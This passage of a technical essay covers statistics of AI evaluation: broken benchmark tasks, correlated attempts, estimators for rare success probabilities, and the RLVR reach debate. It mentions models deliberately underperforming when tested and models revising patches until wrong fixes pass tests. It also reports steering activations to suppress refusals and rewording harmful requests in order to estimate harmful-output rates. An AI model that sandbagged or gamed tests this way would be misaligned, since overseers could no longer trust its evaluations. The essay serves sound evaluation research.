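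| Tests check for features that the task description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description. A model can fix the problem and still fail because it gave the function a different name.

*Patch correctness in automated program repair* warns against applying the 59.4% to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI selected tasks that o3 had trouble with. But those are the tasks that matter for explaining why a solved fraction has stopped rising. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model that failed them and solved all the rest would score about 84%.

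GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description doesn't explicitly specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI took this as a sign that the model had been trained on relevant material. A model can therefore have a nonzero chance of solving a faulty task for reasons unrelated to programming skill.

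The other audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, covers the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. Investigator agents under human supervision classed 200 tasks as broken, and a panel of engineers classed 249 that way. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

Models can still pass some broken tasks, however. The best score on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3%, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, at least a tenth of all tasks are broken but were passed anyway. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that incomplete fixes pass. The engineers identified this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

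A task whose tests reject every correct answer gives the same results as an impossible task, so it lowers the solved fraction but does not change the discovery rate or Chao2's estimate.

The remedy is to audit both the solved and unsolved tasks and remove the broken ones. If 12 of the invented benchmark's 40 unsolved tasks were broken, removing them would raise the solved fraction from 60% to 60/88, or 68%. But a tester who audits only the unsolved tasks can never lower the score, even if some of the 60 solved tasks have tests that accept anything.

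### Attempts that share a wording or a context

Fifty attempts can tell us much less than 50 independent ones if they share something that helps or misleads the model, such as the wording of the prompt, a cached context or a file of saved notes. Let ρ be the correlation between any two attempts. The variance of the success rate combines n variances of p(1 − p) with n(n − 1) covariances of ρp(1 − p), which gives

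variance = [p(1 − p)/n] × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

Statisticians call the second bracket the design effect. Dividing by it gives the number of independent attempts that would be equally informative:

effective attempts = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.1, 50 attempts count as about 8.5 independent ones. No number of attempts counts as more than 1/ρ, which is 10 here.

For example, suppose a model solves a task half the time with one of ten wordings and never with the other nine. Its average success probability over all wordings is 5%. The chance of seeing no successes in 50 attempts is 8% if a tester draws a new wording at random for each attempt, and 90% if the tester draws one wording at random and uses it for all 50. In the second case ρ is 0.47, so the 50 attempts are equivalent to about two independent attempts, which would also both fail 90% of the time at p = 0.05.

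The 50 attempts with one wording are independent evidence about how the model does with that wording, but weak evidence about how it would do with others. The right sample size therefore depends on whether the claim covers only that wording or others too.

For claims about all wordings, using 8.5 attempts instead of 50 raises the bound after 50 failures from 5.8% to about 30%. The 30% figure is approximate because the design effect describes the variance of an average, not the chance of a long run of failures. If p varied between wordings following a Beta distribution with the same ρ, the bound would be about 17%.

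Spreading the same number of attempts over more wordings makes them count as more independent attempts. If each wording is used for m attempts, the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ρ = 0.1, ten attempts at each of five wordings count as about 26 independent attempts, while one attempt at each of 50 wordings counts as 50.

A tester can't estimate ρ from a task with no successes, because every attempt had the same result. The tester has to estimate it from tasks with mixed results, by checking whether successes cluster by wording or by day, and assume the unsolved tasks have a similar ρ.

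### Attempts that learn from earlier ones

The formulas fail when later attempts build on earlier ones, and no correction factor can fix them. Kazdan and colleagues exclude self-reflection, code repair, and jailbreaks that adapt the prompt after each refusal. The formulas also fail for agents that keep notes between attempts and for searches that build new programs from the best earlier ones. The chance of success changes from one attempt to the next, so there is no single p to estimate. It may rise as the model learns from its errors, or fall if the model gets stuck on a bad idea, so fifty failures put no bound on the next attempt's chance of success.

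Feedback from tests can also lead a model to write incorrect answers that pass those tests. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes an experiment in which two models revised their patches using automatically generated tests, while other tests stayed hidden.

| | Passed the generated tests | Of these, failed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, before revision | 229 | 50 |
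| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after revision | 251 | 64 |
| GPT-4o, before revision | 176 | 58 |
| GPT-4o, after revision | 198 | 71 |

Revision increased the number of accepted patches by 22 for each model, but the number of wrong patches that were accepted rose by 14 for Claude and 13 for GPT-4o. More than half of each increase therefore came from wrong patches.

The formulas still work if the feedback stays within an attempt. A tester can count ten tries with feedback as one attempt, provided the model starts over after every ten. If a tester runs 50 such sequences and all fail, the 5.8% bound applies to the chance that a whole sequence succeeds.

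### Other temperatures, prompts, tools and training

Even with independent attempts and a perfect checker, p depends on the sampling settings, and the effect of temperature is especially clear. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) tested four models on programming, mathematics and questions about what people believe in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*. They typically drew 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures.

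At temperature zero, a model always picks the most likely token, so it gives the same answer every time unless there are outside sources of randomness. Its probability p of solving a given question is therefore either 0 or 1. Orly and colleagues found that, on nearly all questions, as temperature rose, p either started at 1 and fell, or started at 0, rose to a peak and then fell.

A model could fail a question of the second kind in all of a million attempts at temperature zero. The zero-success bound would be three in a million, which is correct at that temperature, but the model might solve the question easily at a slightly higher one. Orly and colleagues found a sizeable group of questions like this, where a little randomness was enough to move the model away from a wrong answer.

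*CarBoN* (2025) also notes that many samples at a low temperature can be nearly identical, which wastes most of the budget. The attempts are still independent despite their similarity, but the low temperature has pushed p close to 0 or 1.

Researchers disagree about how much mixing temperatures helps. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that some questions stay unsolved however many samples the model draws at one temperature, and that different temperatures solve different hard problems. Orly and colleagues found that the best possible mixture beat any fixed temperature by about 10% for some numbers of attempts, but that choosing one temperature to suit the number of attempts gave much of this gain. These findings are compatible because a change of temperature may barely move the average score and still determine whether the model can solve a particular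 task.

Suppose a tester splits 50 attempts evenly between five temperatures and all 50 fail. The average p over those temperatures is then at most 5.8%, with 95% confidence. At any one of them, p could still be as high as 26%, the bound for ten failures. The result puts no limit on p at a sixth temperature.

Other settings can matter just as much. GPT-6 Astra's disproof of Erdős conjecture 1 would have counted as a success if the cost limit had been $500 instead of $300. Tools can make a similar difference when a task needs a long calculation or a fact the model doesn't know.

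Further training can change p as well. Dragoi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, then tested it on a different kind of problem. With the most effective method, the share of problems it solved at least a fifth of the time rose from 15% to 34%. The model's success probability on those problems may have been small rather than zero before this training.

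A zero-success bound therefore limits p only under the settings that the tester sampled. It doesn't limit the highest p that someone could reach with a different prompt, tool, budget or fine-tuning, which determines what the model could be made to do. If a model deliberately underperforms when tested, its failures don't show what it would do in ordinary use, even under the same settings. To support a claim that a model can't do something harmful, testers need to sample it with the prompts, tools and extra training that a determined user would try, and report those settings with the bound.

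## Estimating success probabilities too small to observe

Even with the sampling settings fixed, a tester may want to know whether an unsolved task has a success probability of 0.001 or 0.000001. The model would probably solve the first kind of task within a thousand attempts, but would need about 700,000 attempts for an even chance of solving the second. Fifty straight failures are likely in both cases, so a tester can't use them to distinguish the two.

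Plain sampling gives a useful estimate of p only after several successes. Ten successes give a relative standard error of about 32%, and collecting them takes about 10/p attempts, or ten million when p is one in a million. Other methods need far fewer attempts, but each relies on an assumption to make up for the missing successes.

### Multiplying the success rates of the steps

Some tasks break into steps that the model must complete in order. A tester can start the model at each step, with the earlier steps already done, and measure how often it completes that step. Multiplying these success rates gives an estimate of p. Phuong and colleagues used this milestone method in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), a Google DeepMind study.

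Suppose a task has four steps and the model completes each one 20% of the time. Its chance of solving the whole task is p = 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, so there is a 92% chance that 50 attempts at the whole task would all fail. With 100 tries at each step, we expect about 20 successes per step, which gives an estimate of p with a relative standard error of about 40%. Those 400 tries are about as much work as 100 whole attempts, but estimating p that precisely from whole attempts alone would take about 3,900 of them.

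Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, prove that splitting a task never increases the variance, provided the milestones really are necessary. With N tries per step, or N whole attempts, the squared relative errors are roughly

- by steps: Σ(1/pᵢ − 1)/N = 16/N
- whole task: (1/p − 1)/N = 624/N

where pᵢ is the success rate at step i. Splitting the task therefore reduces the variance by a factor of 39 in this example.

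If the model fails every try at one step, the estimate is zero, but the rule of three still gives an upper bound on that step's success rate. After 100 failures at the last step, the bound is 3%, so p is at most about 0.2³ × 0.03 = 0.00024, taking the other three rates as known. A hundred failures at the whole task would only show that p is below 3%.

The product of the step rates underestimates p if the model can also solve the task another way. Suppose the model ignores the four steps in 2% of its attempts and tries a shortcut that works half the time. The shortcut adds 0.01 to p, raising it to about 0.0116, but the product is still about 0.0016, roughly a seventh of the true value. The tester would think the model needs 433 attempts for an even chance of success, when it needs only 60.

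**Early choices.** The result also depends on where each step starts. Suppose an expert writes the starting point for steps 2 to 4, and the model completes each of them 20% of the time from there. When the model does step 1 itself, half of its successes leave messy code that cuts the success rate of each later step to 5%. The true p is then

0.2 × (½ × 0.2³ + ½ × 0.05³) = 0.0008,

half of the estimate. The tester can avoid this error by starting each step from the model's own successful attempts at the previous one, which include messy code in the right proportion. But if only a few attempts got that far, many later tries share the same start and so count as fewer independent ones.

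Højmark and colleagues estimated success rates on ten multi-step tasks from the model's own attempts at each milestone, with 100 attempts per milestone. Several tasks were adapted from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. They tested GPT-4o on most tasks and GPT-3.5 on the easier ones, then compared each estimate with the success rate measured over 100 attempts at the whole task. When the model had to submit every intermediate answer correctly and in order, only one of the ten measured rates fell outside the estimate's confidence interval. When only the final answer counted, all ten estimates were too low, and seven of the measured rates fell outside the interval. The table shows five of the tasks, with estimates from a second method that relies on an expert.

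| Task | Measured success rate | Milestone estimate | Expert-guided estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated doubling | 96% | 95% | 0.4% |
| Freon volume | 91% | 56% | 0.2% |
| Scavenger hunt | 79% | 39% | 0.4% |
| Secret Santa | 48% | 32% | 1.7% |
| Agent script | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

The milestone estimate was too low by at most a factor of two on nine of the ten tasks, and by a factor of about 30 on the tenth, the agent script. The agent script was also the only task with a measured success rate below 25%, so it is the only one that resembles the tasks that need this method. Three successes in 100 attempts is a rough measurement, but even the lower end of its 95% interval, 0.6%, is six times the estimate.

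Højmark and colleagues chose tasks with a natural order, which favoured the method. They expect larger errors on work such as debugging a big program, where there are many places to start. If the starting points are realistic, the milestone product estimates the chance of succeeding by one route. It can therefore support a claim that the model can solve a task, but not a claim that it can't.

### Letting an expert choose the next step

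When a model couldn't complete a task even with milestones, Phuong and colleagues used expert best-of-N. At each step the model writes several possible continuations, the tester sorts them from most to least probable, and an expert picks the first one that seems likely to make progress. Ordinary best-of-N instead chooses among finished answers. To correct for the expert's help, the tester multiplies the estimate by 1/(i(i + 1)) whenever the expert picks the i-th continuation. The factor is 1/2 for the first, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. If the expert picks the first, third, first and second over four steps, the estimate of p is 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/288, or about 0.35%.

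The factors add up to 1 over all values of i, so they can serve as a prior for which continuation the expert will pick. But they don't depend on how many of the continuations would have worked. If nearly all would have worked, the model hardly needed the expert and the factor should be close to 1, yet it is never above 1/2. In the repeated doubling task, GPT-3.5 had to submit 1, then 2, then 4 and so on, through eight milestones. It succeeded 96% of the time, but the expert-guided estimate was 0.4%, or about (1/2)⁸, which is the result if the expert accepts the model's first suggestion eight times in a row.

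The expert-guided estimates were too low on all ten tasks, by factors of about 4 to more than 400. Højmark and colleagues made only three expert-guided runs per task and left failed runs out of the average, which can only have raised the estimates. They also show that no rescaling would fix the method. Each trivial step added to an easy task, such as printing a greeting at the end, halves its estimate without making the task harder, so with enough added steps an easy task gets the same estimate as a very hard one.

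A better correction would have the expert mark every continuation that makes progress. If 12 of 16 do, the factor is 0.75. This is the milestone method with an expert as the checker, so it would still miss any route the expert doesn't recognise. It would also take even more of the expert's time.

### Sampling from an altered model

Importance sampling draws answers from an altered model that succeeds more often, then corrects for the alteration:

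estimated p = (1/n) × the sum, over successful answers, of P(answer)/Q(answer),

where P and Q are the answer's probabilities under the original and altered models. If an answer is 100 times as likely under the altered model, each appearance counts as a hundredth of a success. The estimate is unbiased as long as the altered model can produce every successful answer that the original can.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error into two parts:

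squared relative error = (1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r].

Here r is the altered model's success probability, and D measures how unevenly the alteration boosts the probabilities of different successful answers. D is zero if the alteration multiplies all these probabilities by the same factor. In that case, with r = 0.2, 100 samples give a relative standard error of 20%, however small p is. Plain sampling would need 25 million attempts for the same precision at p = 0.000001.

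In practice D can be large without the tester knowing. Suppose a task has two correct answers, with probabilities 0.001 and 0.0006, so p = 0.0016. The altered model raises the first to 0.1 but lowers the second to 0.00001. In 1,000 samples, the first answer appears about 100 times, and the second has about a 1% chance of appearing at all. The estimate is about 0.001 if the second answer doesn't appear and about 0.06 if it does. The estimate is right on average, but 99% of the time it is too low and nothing in the samples looks wrong.

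In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested importance sampling and other methods on tiny models of one to four layers. The models always chose the most likely next token, so the randomness came from the inputs, which were strings of independently drawn tokens. Each method estimated how often a model would output a particular token whose true probability was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton measured the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion inputs, then allowed each method 65,536. Importance sampling, which altered the inputs rather than the model, gave the best estimates, but outputting a single token is much simpler than solving a task.

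Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated the probability that a model's whole answer to a fixed prompt is harmful. This is the same quantity as p for a benchmark task, with a harmful answer counted as a success. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely token, and to 74% at least once in 10,000 random samples. For importance sampling, they drew answers from a version of each model altered by activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, here to make refusal less likely. This came close to the 10,000-sample estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 0.0001 from 500 samples.

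At that level, though, 10,000 plain samples contain only about one harmful answer, so they are a poor standard of comparison. Angell and colleagues also left out requests where plain sampling found no harmful answers, which is where the method would be most useful. For one request they estimate a probability of five in a trillion, which is too small to check by sampling.

Yang and colleagues trained an altered copy of the model for each event. They tested this method on more than 300 events in GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. The events had independently established probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. For GPT-2 events below one in ten million, estimates from 128 samples were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability in 95% of repetitions. At these probabilities, the method was over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling in the tests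 that were easiest to verify, which measured how often certain tokens appeared. That figure includes the computation used for training. The method needs a signal that steers training towards the event, but no examples of the event. If the signal favours some ways of producing the event, the estimate can miss the others.

These methods will be harder to apply to difficult tasks. A model can often write a harmful answer if it doesn't refuse, so a small alteration makes such answers common, but nobody knows a small alteration that does the same for proofs of Erdős conjectures. A tester who already has a solution could put a hint in the prompt and treat the hinted model as the altered one, but the weights would be very unstable for long answers. If the hint makes each token 0.1% more likely on average, it makes a 10,000-token answer about 22,000 times as likely, and at 0.2% it makes the answer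 nearly 500 million times as likely. Angell and colleagues give formulas for reasoning models and conversations of several turns, but haven't tested them.

### Extrapolating from internal activations

Importance sampling still requires finding examples of the rare output. Wu and Hilton also tried methods that don't need such examples and instead use the model's activations just before it chooses a token. Their main method splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts, then pairs every first part with every second part, so n inputs give n² combined activations. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the rare token.

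Suppose the token appears only when both parts are unusually high, and each is high for one input in 1,000. Among 10,000 inputs, we'd expect each part to be high ten times. If the parts are independent, there is only a 1% chance that any of these inputs has both parts high, and recombining the parts gives the correct estimate of 10 × 10/10,000², or one in a million. But uncorrelated parts can still be dependent. If the second part is high in 1% of the cases where the first is, rather than 0.1%, the true probability is ten times the estimate.

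This method did worse than importance sampling in Wu and Hilton's tests. But Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that those tests adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often estimated a probability of zero for the rarest tokens, while the recombination method tended to overestimate.

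Parulekar and Liu's method raises a threshold in stages and multiplies the chances of passing from each stage to the next, so the stages work much like milestones inside the model's activations. It assumes a distribution for the activations rather than independence. Its estimates were less biased than those from recombination but varied more. Recombination scored better when they penalized underestimates much more heavily than overestimates, as a safety tester might. All of these activation methods predict only a single token.

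### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

A company releasing a model may care more about the worst of the millions of prompts users will send than about any single prompt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a small set of test prompts to forecast how likely the worst prompt is to produce an unwanted behaviour. The method first estimates p, the probability of the behaviour, for each test prompt. It then converts the ten highest values to scores, −ln(−ln p), and fits a straight line relating the scores to the logarithm of how rare they are among the prompts. Extending the line predicts the score of the top prompt in 10,000 or 100,000.

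Extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples, predicts the straight line if the scores have a Gumbel-type tail. This is one of three shapes that tails usually approach. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then multiplies −ln p by the same factor, which is 2/3 in this example. The last two rows are forecasts.

| Number of prompts | Highest p to expect |
|---|---|
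| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a log-normal distribution fitted to all the prompts. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal.

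They also report that 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Of the forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten.

Most of these tests defined p as the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute to calculate from the model's token probabilities. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the probabilities were probably much higher, which leaves less room for large errors.

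They acknowledge that a forecast based on ten prompts depends heavily on which prompts are in the test set, and that the highest p in a future set depends partly on chance. They also assume that users' prompts resemble the test prompts, an assumption that fails if attackers adapt. Their tests cover at most three orders of magnitude, because checking longer forecasts would take millions of prompts.

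The method forecasts the highest p among many prompts and can't estimate p for one task. It needs p for each test prompt as an input. On a benchmark, it would predict the success probability of the easiest task in a larger collection, while a Beta distribution fitted to all the tasks is meant to predict how many the model would solve. Importance sampling can supply the inputs. Angell and colleagues estimated p for 7,725 reworded harmful requests and used 30% of them to predict the highest values among the rest. The predictions were accurate, but the remaining group was only a little more than twice as large as the one used to make them.

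### When to make more attempts instead

Running more attempts is usually the better choice when the tester can afford it, because it requires the fewest assumptions. For a short problem with an automatic checker, the 433 straight failures needed to conclude that a task is out of reach at 100 attempts may cost only a few dollars.

Milestones are worth using when each attempt is long or expensive and the task requires reaching them in a fixed order, for example when the model has to find a password before it can open a file. The tester should first try the method on an easier task of the same kind, where whole attempts succeed often enough to check the product of the milestone probabilities against the measured success rate. Expert guidance is too expensive and too inaccurate for estimating p, but it can show which steps the model fails without help.

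Importance sampling suits behaviour that a model tends to suppress, when p is too low for plain sampling and the tester has the model's weights. Before trusting a very small estimate, the tester should check that the method agrees with plain sampling on prompts with higher p. To predict how a model will behave across many users, a tester may learn more by trying new prompts and making an extreme-value forecast than by repeating the same prompts. Angell and colleagues reworded harmful requests without trying to trick the model. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the most harmful of 25 rewordings raised the estimated probability from about one in seven million to one in 700.

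## Comparing the reach of two models

Testers often care less about the size of p than about whether a change to the model has altered it. The best-known dispute of this kind concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a checker marks the model's answers and training makes correct answers more likely. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR lets a model solve tasks that the base model (the same model before this training) couldn't, or only makes the base model's existing solutions more frequent.

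### The curves cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions. For mathematics, they tested LLaMA-3.1-8B and several Qwen2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters on six benchmarks, ranging from school word problems to the AIME competition. They gave both versions of each model the same prompt, a temperature of 0.6 and up to 16,384 tokens per answer. They sampled 128 answers per problem on most of the larger benchmarks and 1,024 on the two small competition sets.

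The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of 272 undergraduate problems in mathematics and science, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points, or roughly 24 problems, with 128 attempts per problem. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because a gap that large between equally good models would be unusual unless they got different results on more than about 150 of the 272 problems.

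Yue and colleagues found the same pattern on programming problems and on mathematical questions about images. By contrast, a distilled model, which is trained on a stronger model's answers, beat the base model at every k.

The crossing doesn't always happen, however. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B with six different reinforcement learning algorithms, the base model solved 69.1% of 821 held-out olympiad-level problems in 256 attempts, and the trained models solved between 67.0% and 69.7%. Three of the six did slightly better than the base model, and all six did better on MATH500, an easier benchmark. The clearest loss came from training for longer with GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to each problem and rewards those that score above the group's average.

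| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

### From a crossing to a smaller reach

Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR narrows the range of problems a model can solve, and that the base model sets the limit on what the trained one can do. A crossing supports this only if several other things are true:

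- The gap at large k comes from the training, not from luck in the attempts.
- The successes at large k are real solutions, not guesses.
- The sampling settings are equally suitable for both models.
- The trained model solves no problems that are beyond the base model. A lower total doesn't establish this, because a model can gain 10 problems and lose 20.
- The model that leads at the largest k tested would also lead at larger k.

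RLVR makes a model's answers less varied, which could make a comparison at the same temperature unfair. When the trained model's temperature was raised until its answers were as varied as the base model's, it did slightly better at large k but still scored below the base model.

Researchers listed the problems each model solved to test whether training had made any new ones solvable. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a stretch of about 50 programming problems, another base model solved four that its trained version didn't, and the trained version solved one that the base model didn't. These results are consistent with training making few or no new problems solvable, but the lists are too short to establish it. If the two models were equally good on AIME and four problems were solved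 by only one of them, the same model would have solved all four one time in eight.

They also report that the base model assigns high probability to the trained model's answers, so it could have written them itself. But they tested this on only two problems, which is weak evidence that every line of reasoning in the trained model was already in the base model.

### Guessing and Cover@τ

To check whether rare successes were lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On the school word problems, each model had 25 of these. The base model gave at least one correct answer with sound reasoning on 24 of its problems, and the trained model did so on 23. For AIME, they first removed problems that the model could sometimes answer without any reasoning, which left 18. The base model had sound reasoning on five of its six rarely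 solved problems (leaving out one unclear case), and the trained model on four of six. So the base model's rare successes are not mostly luck, but a count of five against four can't show which model has the greater reach.

Dragoi and colleagues argue that pass@k at large k is misleading on mathematics with short answers, because enough guesses will eventually hit the right one. This probably favours the base model, whose wrong answers are more varied. They prefer Cover@τ, the share of tasks with p of at least τ, which is related to pass@k by

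pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k − 1) × Cover@τ dτ,

where τ runs from 0 to 1. Pass@k is thus a weighted average of Cover@τ, and the weights shift towards zero as k grows. At k = 256, half the weight falls on thresholds below 0.27%, and 95% on thresholds below 1.2%. The formula also explains what a crossing means. If the trained model had the higher Cover@τ at every threshold, it would have the higher pass@k at every k. When the curves cross, the base model must have more tasks above some low threshold, and the trained model more above some higher one.

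Changing the threshold can also change which training method looks best. The table shows results on integration problems for a model trained on other kinds of algebra. PPO is an older algorithm than GRPO, GSPO is a variant of GRPO, and KL-Cov adds a penalty that helps keep answers varied.

| Training | pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7% | 55.7% | 39.7% |
| GRPO | 59.7% | 66.0% | 48.7% |
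| KL-Cov | 58.6% | 62.0% | 56.3% |
| PPO | 57.9% | 60.0% | 55.7% |
| GSPO | 56.1% | 57.7% | 48.0% |

GRPO ranks first on pass@1 and Cover@0.2, but KL-Cov and PPO solve more problems reliably. On a set of probability problems, the base model had a much higher pass@k at large k, but its Cover@τ dropped sharply by τ = 0.025, which is below the 1/30 success rate of guessing randomly among the 30 possible answers.

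Cover@τ excludes tasks that a model can genuinely solve but rarely does. A task with p = 0.05 counts as unsolved under Cover@0.2, although 50 attempts would solve it 92% of the time. If the task is to prove a theorem and Lean checks the proof, one success is enough. Lowering τ would count these tasks as solved, but it would also count tasks solved by guessing. Cover@τ is therefore a good measure of reliability, but it can't be used to settle a dispute about reach. Guessing doesn't fully explain the dispute, because the curves also crossed on programming problems, where a random guess has almost no chance of passing the tests.

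### False "newly solved" tasks

The opposing argument is based on problems that the trained model solved and the base model never did. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) states that the boundary of what the model can solve has moved if previously unsolved problems become solvable with the same large number of attempts.

An unchanged model can pass this test. When a task has p = 0.5%, all 256 attempts fail 28% of the time, and another 256 attempts with the same model solve the task 72% of the time. In the invented benchmark, the fitted Beta model predicts that 50 fresh runs of the same language model would solve about four of the 40 previously unsolved tasks and fail to solve about four of the 60 previously solved ones, leaving the total unchanged.

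*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to estimate how much of this happens in practice. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs (passes through the training problems) and tested it on 976 problems from three other benchmarks. Given 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 711 and failed to solve the other 265. The table shows how many of those 265 the trained model solved.

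| | After 2 epochs | After 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| At least one success | 70 | 38 |
| At least two | 27 | 17 |
| At least five | 3 | 3 |

They worked out how easily luck could produce such results. If training left p unchanged, the successes would be equally likely to fall anywhere among the 512 attempts by the two models. The chance that all c of them fall in the trained model's 256 is

C(256, c) / C(512, c),

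which is 50% for one success, 25% for two and 3% for five. They therefore treat five or more successes as unlikely to be luck.

That is right for a problem chosen in advance, but these results came from a search of 976 problems. A problem with p = 1% has a 0.9% chance of no successes in one set of 256 attempts and at least five in the next, so a hundred such problems would produce about one false discovery. After a search of all 976, it would take 14 successes on a particular problem to call it newly within reach.

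The total is more informative. If the base model made another 256 attempts, it should newly solve as many problems as it would gain by going from 256 attempts to 512. In Yuan and colleagues' main results, it solved about 38 more problems across the three benchmarks with 256 attempts than with 128. The next doubling would probably add slightly fewer, perhaps 30 to 35. This estimate is rough, partly because the base model solved more problems in the main results than the 711 here. The 38 problems newly solved after 20 epochs are hardly more than luck would produce, but the 70 after two epochs are about twice what luck would produce. Early training probably brought some new problems within reach of 256 attempts.

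By the end of training, the model had lost 152 of the 711 problems that the base model solved and gained 38 that the base model did not solve. An unchanged model would gain and lose equal numbers on average, so each count should be 95, give or take about seven. The observed counts are far outside that range. For this trained model, the loss of reach at 256 attempts is real, though the evidence comes from a single training run.

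Other training methods avoid most of the loss. Yuan and colleagues propose concentrating training on problems that the model rarely or never solves. Their trained model solved three more of the 30 problems on AIME 2025 than the base model did, two more of 500 on MATH-500 and about one more of 272 on Minerva, and tied on the fourth benchmark. This is good evidence that RLVR needn't shrink a model's reach, but the gains are too small to be much evidence that RLVR extends it.

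In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller Qwen model on easy problems, hard problems or both, and compared the pass@128 of the trained models with that of the base model.

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.9 points | −5.1 | −1.1 |
| Easy only | −2.4 | −4.7 | −1.8 |
| Hard only | +1.1 | −0.9 | +0.2 |

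They also tested the model on only the problems that the base model had never solved, and its score rose steadily as training on hard problems continued. Because this selection sets the base model's score to zero, even an unchanged model would appear to improve on a retest. But an unchanged model would then score about the same on every later test, so the steady rise is better evidence of learning. During the same training, the model became worse at easier problems, and its overall pass@128 eventually fell.

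### Why rarely solved tasks drop out

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* offers an explanation for the losses. GRPO typically samples about eight answers per problem. If p = 1%, all eight are wrong 92% of the time, so there is no correct answer to reinforce. Meanwhile, updates from other problems keep changing the model, and it can lose the rare solution before training ever rewards it.

In the paper's own experiment, pass@256 fell by an average of 39 points over three training runs on problems with p between about 0.2% and 10%. The paper was right to sort the problems with one set of base-model attempts and measure the change with another, because even an unchanged model appears to lose tasks when it is sampled again, mostly ones it rarely solves. But the results need confirmation. The paper reports about 654 lost problems in this difficulty range and only 201 overall, so the two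 counts can't come from the same set of problems. Several of its scores also match those of Yue and colleagues to the decimal, so it shouldn't count as an independent replication.

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, agree about the early stage of training. They show that the expected update to a token is proportional to its current probability, so a rare but correct step barely changes at first. They predict a later stage in which common solutions can't get much more likely and rare ones start to become more likely. If they are right, longer training should eventually extend reach. But pass@k at large k fell in the long runs described above, so if this later stage exists, those runs didn't get to it.

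### Designing the comparison

These studies would benefit most from a second test of the base model. The tester fixes the tasks and settings, makes N attempts per task with the base model, and records which tasks it fails. The tester then makes N new attempts per task with both models. The number of previously failed tasks that the base model solves in the second round is the number to expect from luck.

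Suppose a tester does this for the invented benchmark, with these results.

| | Of the 40 tasks unsolved at first | Of the 60 solved at first | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, 50 fresh runs | 4 | 56 | 60 |
| Trained model, 50 runs | 10 | 54 | 64 |

Training can be credited with about six of the ten tasks that the trained model solved but that went unsolved in the first test. The repeat test shows that about four of the ten would have been solved without training.

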